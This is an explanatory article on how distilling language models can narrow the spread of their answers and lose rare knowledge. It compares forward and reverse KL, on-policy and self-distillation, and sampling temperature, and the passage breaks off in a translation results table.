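# Does Distillation Erase Minority Views and Rare Knowledge?

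## What is distillation, and what could a student lose?

Knowledge distillation means training one machine-learning model, called the student, to imitate another, called the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it runs faster and costs less, and it may fit on a laptop or a phone. Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released language models they trained at least partly by distillation.

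A small student can rarely copy a large teacher exactly, and its errors may not be spread evenly. It might reproduce the teacher's common answers but lose uncommon ones, such as an obscure date, an odd but valid solution, an opinion that one person in ten holds, or competent prose in a language with few speakers. Whether that happens depends on how developers distil the teacher and on what counts as a loss.

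### Learning from probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

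Suppose a user asks a teacher whether a town should close its main street to cars, and requests a one-letter answer: A for yes, B for no, C for weekends only. The teacher gives A a probability of 70%, B 20% and C 10%. This answer is a single token, but ordinary prose answers have many, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Halving the temperature changes 70/20/10 to roughly 91/7/2, and doubling it gives about 52/28/20.

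Ordinary training uses only the token that came next in some human text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) instead trained students on all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets. They named the method distillation, but credited an earlier version to Rich Caruana and his collaborators. In the paper's example, an image classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The ratios between the probabilities of unlikely answers therefore hold information about how the teacher generalises, which a single label does not include.

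These probabilities can be so small that they barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both models while the student learned, then set the student's back to 1. From its early days, distillation was partly a way to pass on information about unlikely answers. But in the same experiments, moderate temperatures worked better than high ones when the student was far too small for the task, with 30 units in each hidden layer. Hinton and colleagues took this as a sign that such a student can do better by ignoring the least likely answers.

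### Three ways to distil a language model

Logit distillation applies soft targets to text. At every position in a document, training pushes the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, so on the street question the student learns from all three numbers. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models normally need to share a vocabulary.

Sample-based distillation needs only text. The teacher writes answers and the student trains on them. From one reply to the street question, the student gets one letter, most often A, and no sign that the other letters had any probability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the soft target collapsing onto the sampled token, which makes the procedure ordinary fine-tuning. Proprietary teachers are usually distilled this way because, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026)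 points out, many companies that sell access to closed models do not expose logits.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain the reason for this with the example of a student solving a math problem. Once the student makes a wrong step, the teacher's own solution no longer shows how to continue. A teacher that scores the student's draft can give guidance at that point, although the guidance may be unreliable after a mistake the teacher would not have made.

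A developer who matches probabilities must also choose how to measure the mismatch. The common choices are two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $t_j$ for the teacher's probability of token $j$ and $s_j$ for the student's, they are

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_j t_j \log\frac{t_j}{s_j} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_j s_j \log\frac{s_j}{t_j}$$

Forward KL penalises the student for giving little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Classical training on soft targets minimises forward KL, because its loss differs from forward KL only by a term that the student cannot change. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, stress that a developer can use either divergence on text generated by either the teacher or the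 student.

### Where developers use it

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Google's Gemma models use logit distillation at this stage. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes smaller models learning from a large model's next-token probabilities, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation for every model in the family. To save computation, the Gemma 3 team sampled 256 tokens at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and set the target to zero for the rest, which make up more than 99.9% of the 262,000-entry vocabulary. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pre-training recipe, which suggests that the practice has continued.

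Mid-training comes next and continues text prediction on a smaller, better corpus. He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* that researchers had studied distillation almost entirely in the other two stages, even as leading developers increasingly used it in training.

Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant, and it can use all three methods. For its smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen team first used text that larger models had written, then had each student write its own responses and matched its logits to a teacher's. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), this took a tenth of the computing hours of the full four-stage process used for the largest models. DeepSeek uses distillation to merge models as well as to shrink them. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate specialist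 models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled more than ten of them into one student, on-policy and with reverse KL over the full vocabulary. This replaced a reinforcement learning stage (training on rewards) in its previous recipe.

Public descriptions often give less detail than these. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) presents Meta's 30-billion-parameter open model as a distilled version of Muse but doesn't describe the method. Outsiders can't tell whether the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities or from text alone, so they have little basis for guessing what it lost.

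### Measuring a spread of answers

Entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$, measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. The teacher's 70/20/10 split has an entropy of about 1.16 bits. An even three-way split would have 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers, and a model that always chose A would have zero.

The tail is the set of answers that each have low probability. In the example, C represents the tail. A real tail may hold thousands of answers, each far rarer than one in ten, that together make up a substantial share of the probability. Sharpening shifts probability from the less likely answers to the most likely ones. A student that answers 91/7/2 has sharpened the teacher's distribution, and the student's entropy is about 0.51 bits.

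Coverage is the share of a reference distribution to which a model still gives reasonable probability, so it depends on the cut-off for "reasonable". With a cut-off of 5%, the sharpened student covers A and B, which make up 90% of the teacher's answers, while with a cut-off of 1% it covers all of them.

A student can have the same entropy as its teacher but give answers in different proportions, which matters a good deal for minority views. A student that answered 10/20/70, with weekends-only now the most common answer, would have exactly the teacher's entropy and would misrepresent the teacher badly.

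### Four losses that are easy to confuse

Discussions of what distillation destroys often treat different kinds of loss as one. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) offers a useful checklist of losses that headline scores don't reflect, but it puts rare modes, minority classes, human heterogeneity and the tails of generated data in a single row. These need different tests, and evidence that distillation loses one is weak evidence that it loses another.

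A student's output could become less varied in form. For example, a user who asks for ten short stories might get ten about lighthouse keepers. Some evidence is reassuring. The Qwen team reports that logit distillation improved its small models' Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem succeeds, which would be hard to achieve if every attempt were the same. But Pass@64 captures only variety that leads to a correct answer, so it doesn't measure variety in stories.

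A narrower range of opinions is different from less varied wording. A student might argue for closing the street in a hundred different phrasings and never argue against it. Another might reply only in single letters and still keep the 70/20/10 split. Zucchet and Linderman's entropy is an average over every token position, so it mixes variation in wording with variation in opinion, and a fall could come from either.

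Unlike a question of opinion, a factual question has one right answer. Suppose the three options were possible years for a treaty and A was correct. Sharpening from 70/20/10 to 91/7/2 would then raise the student's accuracy by 21 points, although the same shift on a question of opinion would make minority views rarer. A student forgets a rare fact when probability moves away from the correct answer, which can happen whether the student's entropy rises or falls.

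Finally, a student can serve a small group badly even if its opinions and factual knowledge don't change. It may misread a dialect or translate poorly into a language with few speakers. Average scores can easily hide these failures. If a group supplies 2% of the test questions and accuracy on those questions drops by 20 points, the overall score falls by 0.4 points. More generally, Wang's main argument is that when a student matches its teacher on one score, we can't conclude anything about abilities the score doesn't measure.

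### Rarer, unvolunteered or gone

"Erased" can mean at least three things. The mildest is that a view has become rarer. If C drops from 10% of the teacher's replies to 2% of the student's, it still appears, but someone who asks the student the question twenty times has about a two in three chance of never seeing it, compared with about one in eight for the teacher.

A student may also never volunteer a view that it can express well. For example, it might write a good case for weekend closures when asked for one, but never mention them when asked an open question. This can happen without distillation. Some applications always pick the most probable token, and under that setting even the 70/20/10 teacher answers A every time.

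In the worst case, the student can no longer produce the view, even with better prompts. If a user asks directly for the weekend argument, the student gives a vague paragraph, a caricature, or the case for full closure mislabeled as the weekend argument.

A student can seem to lack knowledge that it still has, as an experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows. They distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the images the student learned from. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of the errors occurred because its bias towards answering "3", a single number in the network, was much too low. After the researchers raised that bias, the student missed only 14 threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's soft targets on other digits, which can indicate that a particular 2 looks slightly like a 3. When a student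 saw only 7s and 8s, its error rate over all ten digits was 47.3%, and a similar correction reduced it to 13.2%.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from a classifier with ten outputs, and the researchers knew which digit was missing and tuned the correction on the test images. A language model has no single setting that controls an opinion about traffic. The correction also wouldn't work if the student were trained on labels alone, because a student that never sees a 3 or a soft target learns nothing about 3s.

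### Compared with what?

Researchers measure a student's losses against at least three baselines: the teacher, a model of the same size trained without distillation, and a human population. The invented figures below show all three comparisons for the street question.

| | A: yes | B: no | C: weekends only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Teacher | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Distilled student | 75% | 17% | 8% |
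| Same-size model without distillation | 85% | 10% | 5% |

The student has lost some of C compared with the teacher. It looks like a success compared with the undistilled model, because a developer who needs a model of this size would otherwise have ended up with 5%. It falls twelve points short of the townspeople, but ten of those were already missing in the teacher. A different student that answers 60/25/15 would match the teacher less closely than the student in the table does, but would match the town more closely.

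Real results also depend on what the student is compared with. In Hinton and colleagues' digit experiments with the full training set, the distilled student made 74 errors, slightly more than the teacher's 67 but about half the 146 made by the same small network trained without distillation. The second comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network trained alone had none of the usual safeguards against overfitting.

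He and colleagues ran a more careful comparison. They continued training a one-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without a seven-billion-parameter teacher. The student distilled with forward KL scored 57.8% on grade-school mathematics problems, against 40.4% without distillation, and 53.9% on trivia questions, against 56.7%. Comparing the student only with its teacher could not have shown that distillation helped one ability and held back the other. The trivia gap does not prove that the student forgot anything. He and colleagues describe it as slower learning of new facts, but distinguishing that from forgetting would require the student's score before the continued training.

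The right comparison depends on the purpose. Wang defines a loss as a gap between teacher and student, which suits a company that wants to replace an expensive model with a cheaper one that behaves the same way. By that definition, however, a student that moved closer to the townspeople would also show a gap, and Wang accepts that some teacher behaviour is not worth preserving. Someone who cares about minority views for their own sake needs to compare the student with people, and has to decide which people, because the shopkeepers on the main street may not split 50/30/20.

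## Does the training objective favour the majority answer?

If a student can copy the teacher's 70/20/10 split exactly, forward and reverse KL both fall to zero, and the developer's choice between them makes no difference. The choice matters when the student can't match the split, which often happens with small students because the teacher's probabilities depend on details of the prompt that a smaller network may miss.

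### One answer for two towns

Suppose people ask the street question about two towns, a commuter suburb and a market town. The teacher answers "weekends only" 1% of the time for the suburb and 50% of the time for the market town. The student is too small to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so it must give "weekends only" the same probability $s$ in both, which leaves $1-s$ for all other answers combined. The two kinds of prompt are equally common, and training minimises the average divergence.

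Under forward KL, the best $s$ is the arithmetic mean of the teacher's two probabilities. Under reverse KL, it is the geometric mean, rescaled so that the student's probabilities add up to one:

$$s_{\text{forward}} = \frac{0.01 + 0.50}{2} = 0.255 \qquad s_{\text{reverse}} = \frac{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.50}}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.50} + \sqrt{0.99 \times 0.50}} \approx 0.091$$

| Share answering "weekends only" | Suburb | Market town | Both together |
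|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1% | 50% | 25.5% |
| Student, forward KL | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Student, reverse KL | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Forward KL preserves the minority answer's average share but distributes it wrongly across prompts. The student gives that answer about 25 times as often as it should in the suburb and half as often as it should in the market town, and counting answers across all prompts would reveal neither error. Reverse KL cuts the average share by almost two thirds.

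With two possible answers, reverse KL averages the teacher's log-odds, $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, which have no lower limit. One near-zero probability can therefore outweigh strong support elsewhere. If the teacher's figure for the suburb were 0.01% instead of 1%, the forward KL student would barely move, from 25.5% to 25.0%, while the reverse KL student would drop from 9.1% to 1.0%. The student's figure also depends on the mix of prompts. If the suburb's figure stayed at 1% but only one prompt in ten concerned the market town, forward KL would give 5.9% and reverse KL 1.6%. A view that is common in a small group and almost absent outside it is likely to have both few relevant prompts and near-zero probabilities on the rest.

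### Recovering a view that has become rare

Zucchet and Linderman show that forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient once the student is close to the teacher, meaning that the ratio between the two models' probabilities is near one for every token. A low average divergence doesn't guarantee this, because KL weights each token by its probability. A student can assign a very rare token a tenth of the probability the teacher does and barely change the average.

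The gradients show what happens to such a token. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, compare how hard each objective pushes up the logit of token $j$:

$$\text{forward: } t_j - s_j \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } s_j\left(\log\frac{t_j}{s_j} + \text{reverse KL}\right)$$

The reverse KL expression is multiplied by the student's probability $s_j$. Suppose the teacher gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student's probability for C has dropped to 0.1%, with the difference shared between A and B in proportion. The upward push on C is then 0.099 under forward KL and about 0.005 under reverse KL, roughly twenty times weaker. Either objective would eventually restore C, but reverse KL may not do so before training ends, because it is slowest to correct the answers that the student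 has nearly dropped.

Luong and colleagues regard this as a strength because a small student can't match the teacher's probabilities for all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so it does better by concentrating on the likely ones. This may well improve the average reply, but it also makes the student less likely to produce C.

### Why forward KL spreads a student out

For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman prove an exact result about entropy. When training has converged,

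$$\text{student's entropy} = \text{teacher's entropy} + \text{remaining forward KL}$$

where each term is an average over positions in the training text. Since KL is never negative, the student can't have lower average entropy than the teacher. The two towns show the identity at work. The teacher's entropy averages 0.54 bits, the remaining divergence is 0.28 bits, and the forward KL student has an entropy of 0.82 bits. The reverse KL student, which the identity doesn't cover, has 0.44.

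The proof relies on a small change to the student, multiplying the weights of its final layer by a number slightly above one. This scales all the logits by the same factor, as slightly lowering the temperature would. If training has converged, the change can't reduce the loss to first order, so the mean logit weighted by the student's probabilities must equal the mean logit weighted by the teacher's when both are averaged over positions. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant for that position, so the same equality holds for log-probabilities, and therefore $-\sum_j s_j \log s_j$ and $-\sum_j t_j \log s_j$ have the same average. The first expression is the student's entropy, and the second is the cross-entropy loss, which always equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL.

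The result requires forward KL, a final layer that training can rescale, a student at a stationary point of the loss, and measurement on the kind of text the student trained on. The student doesn't have to resemble the teacher. The result holds only on average, so a student's predictions may be sharper than its teacher's at some positions if they are more spread out at others. For example, average entropy could rise while the student's answers to one political question became less varied.

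The identity also doesn't determine where the extra probability goes. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pre-trained models tend to leak probability to tokens that would not occur in real text. A student trained with forward KL may therefore have higher entropy than its teacher simply because it makes more mistakes, without giving minority views any more probability.

Ordinary training on text is a special case where the "teacher" is whatever process produced the text. By the identity, a model's average entropy should then equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman tested this on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions. For models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, entropy and loss agreed closely on the data each model had last trained on. After fine-tuning, they agreed on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pre-training data,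 as expected from the identity's conditions. Entropy and loss also agreed closely in eight Pythia models, an older open family, at the end of pre-training.

Entropy fell during OLMo 2's fine-tuning, even though the loss was a form of forward KL. The fine-tuning data was low in entropy, and forward KL only prevents the student from being narrower on average than whatever it learns from. If a teacher has already lost most of the views held in a town, its student can express a wider range of views than the teacher but still a much narrower range than the townspeople.

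### KL direction or on-policy sampling?

On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, so when an on-policy student produces a narrow range of outputs, either the on-policy training or the reverse KL could be responsible. To separate the two, Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into a base model with 0.6 billion, using mathematics problems. For each teacher, they trained four students, one for each combination of KL direction (forward or reverse) and text source (the teacher's solutions or the student's own).

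In all twelve runs, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. The source of the training text had an effect two to three times smaller, and students trained on their own text ended with higher entropy than students trained on the teacher's. A developer worried about narrowing could apparently keep training the student on its own text and switch from reverse to forward KL.

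Each combination was run only once. The three teachers are also not fully independent tests, because Alibaba distilled all of them from the same larger models and their entropies were almost the same. Still, the KL effect always went in the direction the theory predicts.

### Where reverse KL does not sharpen

Reverse KL has two parts:

$$\text{reverse KL} = -\sum_j s_j \log t_j \;-\; H(\text{student})$$

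The first part pushes the student towards tokens that are likely under the teacher, while the second raises the student's entropy. When the teacher's probabilities are nearly flat, the first part barely favours any token over another, and the second dominates.

Conflicting contexts can have a similar effect. If the teacher in the two-town example instead answers "weekends only" 20% of the time in the suburb and 80% in the market town, both divergences produce a student that gives that answer 50% of the time. The student's entropy is then 1 bit, compared with the teacher's 0.72. Zucchet and Linderman found the same reversal in simulations of a one-layer model with a 64-token vocabulary. Reverse KL raised entropy when the student had too many contexts to fit or the teacher was too diffuse, and lowered it otherwise. In their experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised average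 entropy. It may still raise entropy on particular prompts, most plausibly open-ended ones where the teacher has many likely continuations.

Developers also mix the two divergences using generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose weight runs from 0 (forward KL) to 1 (reverse KL). Early in the simulations, entropy fell gradually as the weight increased, but by convergence most of the change happened in one abrupt drop. In 500-step runs on grade-school mathematics with a model used as its own teacher, forward KL raised entropy from its starting level, while a weight of 0.25 lowered it. The experiment tested only five weights, with one run each, so it can't locate the drop precisely.

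### Cutting off the tail

Comparing two models over a full vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so developers often compare only the $k$ most likely tokens. They then have to decide how to handle the remaining tokens.

One method rescales the probabilities within the selected set. With $k=2$, the teacher's 70/20/10 becomes 78/22, and the student doesn't learn how much probability to give C or anything else outside the set. The other method puts everything left over into one extra category, which Zucchet and Linderman call a tail bucket. The student then learns that 10% of the probability belongs outside the top two, but not which tokens should have it. In a vocabulary of 262,000, those tokens could be typing errors as easily as minority views.

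In the simulations, the effect on entropy also depended on which model chose the tokens. When the student chose them, rescaling left entropy roughly independent of $k$ early in training, whereas the bucket raised entropy as $k$ shrank. When the teacher chose them, the early pattern was the reverse. High entropy under a tail bucket is therefore poor evidence that the student has kept any particular rare answer.

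Letting the student choose which answers are compared also risks leaving out answers it has stopped giving. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) avoided this in some runs by combining the student's ten most likely tokens with the teacher's ten. This protects an answer the student has dropped only if it is among the teacher's ten.

### Narrower students and two proposed corrections

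In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) looked for narrowing where a teacher is undecided. They used reverse KL to distil an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one, and gave both models problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition. Entropy was 1.0 or more at 18.5% of the teacher's tokens and 6.8% of the student's. The comparison doesn't include the student before distillation, so it doesn't show how much of the gap already existed.

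Their correction keeps reverse KL at every position and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, about 15–20% of tokens. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this raised average pass@8 (success in at least one of eight attempts) across six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points for one with 1.7 billion, and 5.1 points for one with 4 billion.

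Jin and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the student for spreading out its probability in any way. It produced about the same entropy as their method, but the student matched the teacher less well where the teacher was uncertain, and its average accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks they compared. Raising entropy alone evidently doesn't restore the teacher's alternatives.

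The better method's forward KL term is deliberately limited to the teacher's sixteen most likely tokens, so that the student doesn't have to fit the less likely ones. The term should help preserve answers B and C in the street question, but it should do little for an answer that the teacher gives once in a thousand replies.

Luong and colleagues found narrowing outside mathematics, in small students that learned to follow instructions. The students trained on fixed text, so on-policy sampling can't have caused it. One measure of variety, the proportion of distinct word pairs, was 0.76 under forward KL and 0.60 under reverse KL. The students' average confidence in their predictions rose from 0.75 to 0.91, which was higher than the teacher's. But a second measure of variety, based on how much a model's outputs overlap with one another, barely differed between the two objectives.

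They trace the overconfidence to an interaction between the correct token in the training text and all the others. Suppose the correct token is A, and the student already gives it 70%, as the teacher does, but splits the other 30% between B and C differently from the teacher. Reverse KL multiplies the penalty for the wrong split by the total probability of B and C. The student can reduce the penalty by correcting the split or by raising A, which leaves less to split. Training therefore keeps pushing A up even after it has reached the teacher's level.

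Their diversity-aware objective replaces that multiplier with a constant, so raising A no longer helps. Average scores improved for all three students they trained. Diversity improved much less, from 0.60 to 0.62 on the word-pair measure, closing about a seventh of the gap to forward KL. The method therefore looks more useful for quality than for diversity.

### When a model teaches itself

In self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra information, such as a correct solution, while the student is given only the question. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a version that uses one of the student's own successful attempts as the extra information. They argue that this version favours common solutions over rare ones even when both are correct.

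Their argument compares the ideal outcome of self-distillation with that of reinforcement learning. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability of solution $y$ before training, $R(y)$ its reward, and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal outcomes are

$$p_{\text{RL}}(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{self}}(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{I(y)/(1+\beta)}$$

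where $I(y)$ is the average increase in the log-probability of $y$ when the model sees a demonstration. Suppose two correct solutions start at 30% and 10%. Reinforcement learning gives them the same reward, so their ratio stays at three to one. In self-distillation, the common solution supplies most of the demonstrations, and seeing one makes similar solutions more likely. If demonstrations double the probability of the common solution and leave the other unchanged, then with $\beta = 0$ the ratio becomes six to one.

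The experiments fit this account. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained two models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, and compared self-distillation with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

| Average over four subjects | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
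| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO on a single attempt but worse over sixteen. The difference was greatest for Olmo in biology, where allowing sixteen attempts instead of one raised the self-distilled model's score only from 53.4% to 56.4%, but raised the GRPO model's from 50.2% to 80.9%. If the self-distilled model got a question wrong once, it usually kept getting it wrong.

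However, pass@16 is a generous measure for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guessed at random among four options would score 99%. Some of GRPO's lead may therefore reflect indecision, and the comparison is better evidence of how varied the answers were than of how much each model knew. Because it compares self-distillation with reinforcement learning and gives no figures for the starting models, it also can't show how much variety self-distillation removed.

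A second task directly measured how varied the models' methods were. The models had to find a path through a graph along chains of related words, such as birds or fruit. Several chains led to the target, and some were shorter than others in the training graphs. The self-distilled model used fewer kinds of chain than the GRPO model, and it failed a test in which the researchers had broken some of the chains. Supplying more varied demonstrations from other models didn't fix this.

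Nicolicioiu and colleagues also found that, on the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16. So Zucchet and Linderman's results on KL direction, which concern token entropy, don't settle how varied whole replies are.

Repeating distillation can make the narrowing worse, because a model that has lost entropy becomes the next teacher. In Zucchet and Linderman's self-distillation runs on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. Using a slowly changing moving average of past students as the teacher prevented the collapse under a mixed divergence.

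More entropy isn't always better, even for developers who want to avoid collapse, because self-distillation with forward KL can make the student's predictions too spread out. In *E2-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher the reference solution to each mathematics problem, and the student's entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there. Their correction uses forward KL at tokens where the student is more concentrated than the teacher, and reverse KL where it is more spread out. They also replaced the reference solution with a worked solution to a similar problem. With both changes, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 48.9% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 44.6% for ordinary forward KL self-distillation. Most of the gain came from the changes to the objective, which reached 48.4% without the new examples.

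### Accuracy and repeated attempts

Reverse KL often gives better answers, so developers have a practical reason to accept some narrowing. Luong and colleagues scored answers by their overlap with reference answers, and their smallest student scored 19.3 with reverse KL and 16.7 with forward KL. The advantage shrank as students grew, and the largest student, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 21.07 with reverse KL and 20.91 with forward KL. This pattern is consistent with reverse KL mainly helping students that are too small to match the teacher's whole distribution.

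Jin and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL on-policy. Reverse KL had the higher average accuracy on three of four mathematics benchmarks, by about one point or less. On pass@8, each direction scored higher on two. Forward KL did far worse for Liu, Lou and colleagues. After about 50 training steps, their student's entropy rose sharply, and its AIME score fell towards zero and didn't recover. Their students were already reasoning models that wrote very long solutions, which may have given errors more room to build up.

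Part of reverse KL's lead may come from the sampling temperature used in tests. In Zucchet and Linderman's Qwen3 experiment, forward KL students did worse than the untrained student at a temperature of 1, but at 0.6 all twelve distilled students beat it, scoring 43.0% to 46.3% against 42.9%. If a student's answers are too spread out, a user can sharpen them by lowering the temperature. Raising the temperature of a sharpened student brings back rare answers, but it can't restore proportions the student never learned.

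Distillation also improves many students' scores when they get several attempts at a problem, which seems hard to reconcile with a loss of variety. On-policy distillation with reverse KL raised average pass@8 across six mathematics and coding benchmarks from 35.3% to 49.6% for Liu, Lou and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter student, and from 58.4% to 64.0% for their seven-billion-parameter one. The correction in *E2-OPSD* raised pass@8 on logic puzzles from 78.3% to 83.8% for one model, though its other gains on logic and code were 1.3 points or less. The Qwen team's improvement in Pass@64 is another example.

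These results are good evidence that distillation doesn't always reduce the number of problems a student can solve, but weaker evidence that it preserves different ways of solving them. If a student's chance of solving a problem rises from 5% to 20% per attempt, its pass@8 rises from 34% to 83%, even if every successful attempt uses the same method. The seven-billion-parameter student also improved by 5.6 points only relative to its own earlier score, and remained nearly 14 points below its 32-billion-parameter teacher, which averaged 77.6%.

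Jin and colleagues' largest student showed the trade-off that critics of reverse KL would predict. With on-policy distillation, its average accuracy was 41.5%, and it solved 56.7% of problems at least once in eight tries (pass@8). With conventional distillation, which used forward KL and the teacher's text, the figures were 36.6% and 58.0%. The two smaller students showed no such trade-off, and the methods differed in more than KL direction, so this is only weak evidence that reverse KL was the cause.

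Results from on-policy post-training shouldn't be applied to pre-training, where distillation normally uses forward KL on existing text. The entropy identity is a better guide there, and it predicts that the student's distribution will be, on average, at least as spread out as the one it learns from. If a developer truncates the teacher's probabilities, the student learns from the truncated distribution instead of the teacher's original one.

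Most of these experiments use mathematics, with some science, logic and code, and none of them measures how a model divides its answers on a question of opinion. In mathematics, sharpening can mean fewer mistakes, and a second correct solution to the same problem adds nothing to pass@k. The two-town example suggests that reverse KL would do the most damage where a view is common in one setting and almost absent in others, and where the student is too small to distinguish the settings. To test this, researchers would need to ask the teacher and the student questions on which people disagree, and count each model's answers separately for each group.

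## How much is lost when the student learns only from the teacher's samples?

A student trained only on the teacher's samples can still learn how common a rare answer is, even without access to the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher answers the street question 10,000 times, about 1,000 replies will be "weekends only", and a student trained on all 10,000 can learn the 10% share from the counts.

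*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how fine-tuning on a teacher's answers relates to forward KL. Minimising forward KL over whole answers means maximising the average log-probability that the student gives to answers drawn from the teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on a sample of those answers does this approximately. With enough samples, it trains the student to match the teacher's full distribution, including minority answers.

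This holds only if the samples follow the teacher's own probabilities and there are plenty of them. In practice developers often lower the temperature, draw a limited number of answers and throw some of them away.

### Lowering the temperature

At temperature $T$, the teacher gives each answer a probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. For the street question at a temperature of 0.8, the exponent is 1.25, which turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.640, 0.134 and 0.056. Dividing by their sum, 0.830, gives 77%, 16% and 7%. The last column below is for an answer the teacher gives once in 100,000 replies.

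| Temperature | A: yes | B: no | C: weekends only | A very rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.8 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 0.6 | 86% | 11% | 3% | 1 in 140 million |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 1 in 5.4 billion |
| Always the likeliest token (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% | Never |

Lowering the sampling temperature $T$ reduces the probabilities of the rarest answers by the largest factor, because it raises the ratio between any two answers' probabilities to the power $1/T$. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio, so 7 to 1 becomes 49 to 1, and 70,000 to 1 becomes 4.9 billion to 1.

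In the table, each answer is one token. In prose, a view that people phrase in many ways can lose more of its share. Suppose C's 10% is split among ten different opening words with 1% each, while A and B each have a single standard opening. At a temperature of 0.5, C's total share then falls to 0.2% instead of 2%.

Developers often combine a lower temperature with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) used training data generated at a temperature of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.9. At that temperature, the street teacher's shares are 81% for A, 14% for B and 5% for C. A and B together exceed 90%, so C would never appear in the data, however many answers the teacher wrote.

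The effect of temperature alone is reversible in principle. A student that had learned 77/16/7 exactly would return to 70/20/10 if a user sampled from it at a temperature of 1.25 (1/0.8). Real students also have errors among their rare outputs, and a higher temperature makes those more common too. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tested a base model on programming problems at twelve temperatures. The chance of at least one correct program in 100 attempts peaked at 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6 and dropped steeply near 3.0. Even at the peak, the correct programs were less varied in structure than those from the same model after fine-tuning for variety (0.175 against 0.264 on a measure of structural difference). None of the temperatures tested brought the base model up to the fine-tuned model's level of variety.

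### Training on the likeliest answer

Early work on language models used something close to the bottom row of the table. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained small translation models on translations that a large model produced with beam search. Beam search extends several promising partial translations at once and returns roughly the most probable one. The English-to-German results below are for a student with about two-fifths of the teacher's parameters. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. Perplexity measures how improbable the human translations are under the model, so lower perplexity is better.

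| Model | BLEU, greedy | Perplexity | Probability of its own top translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
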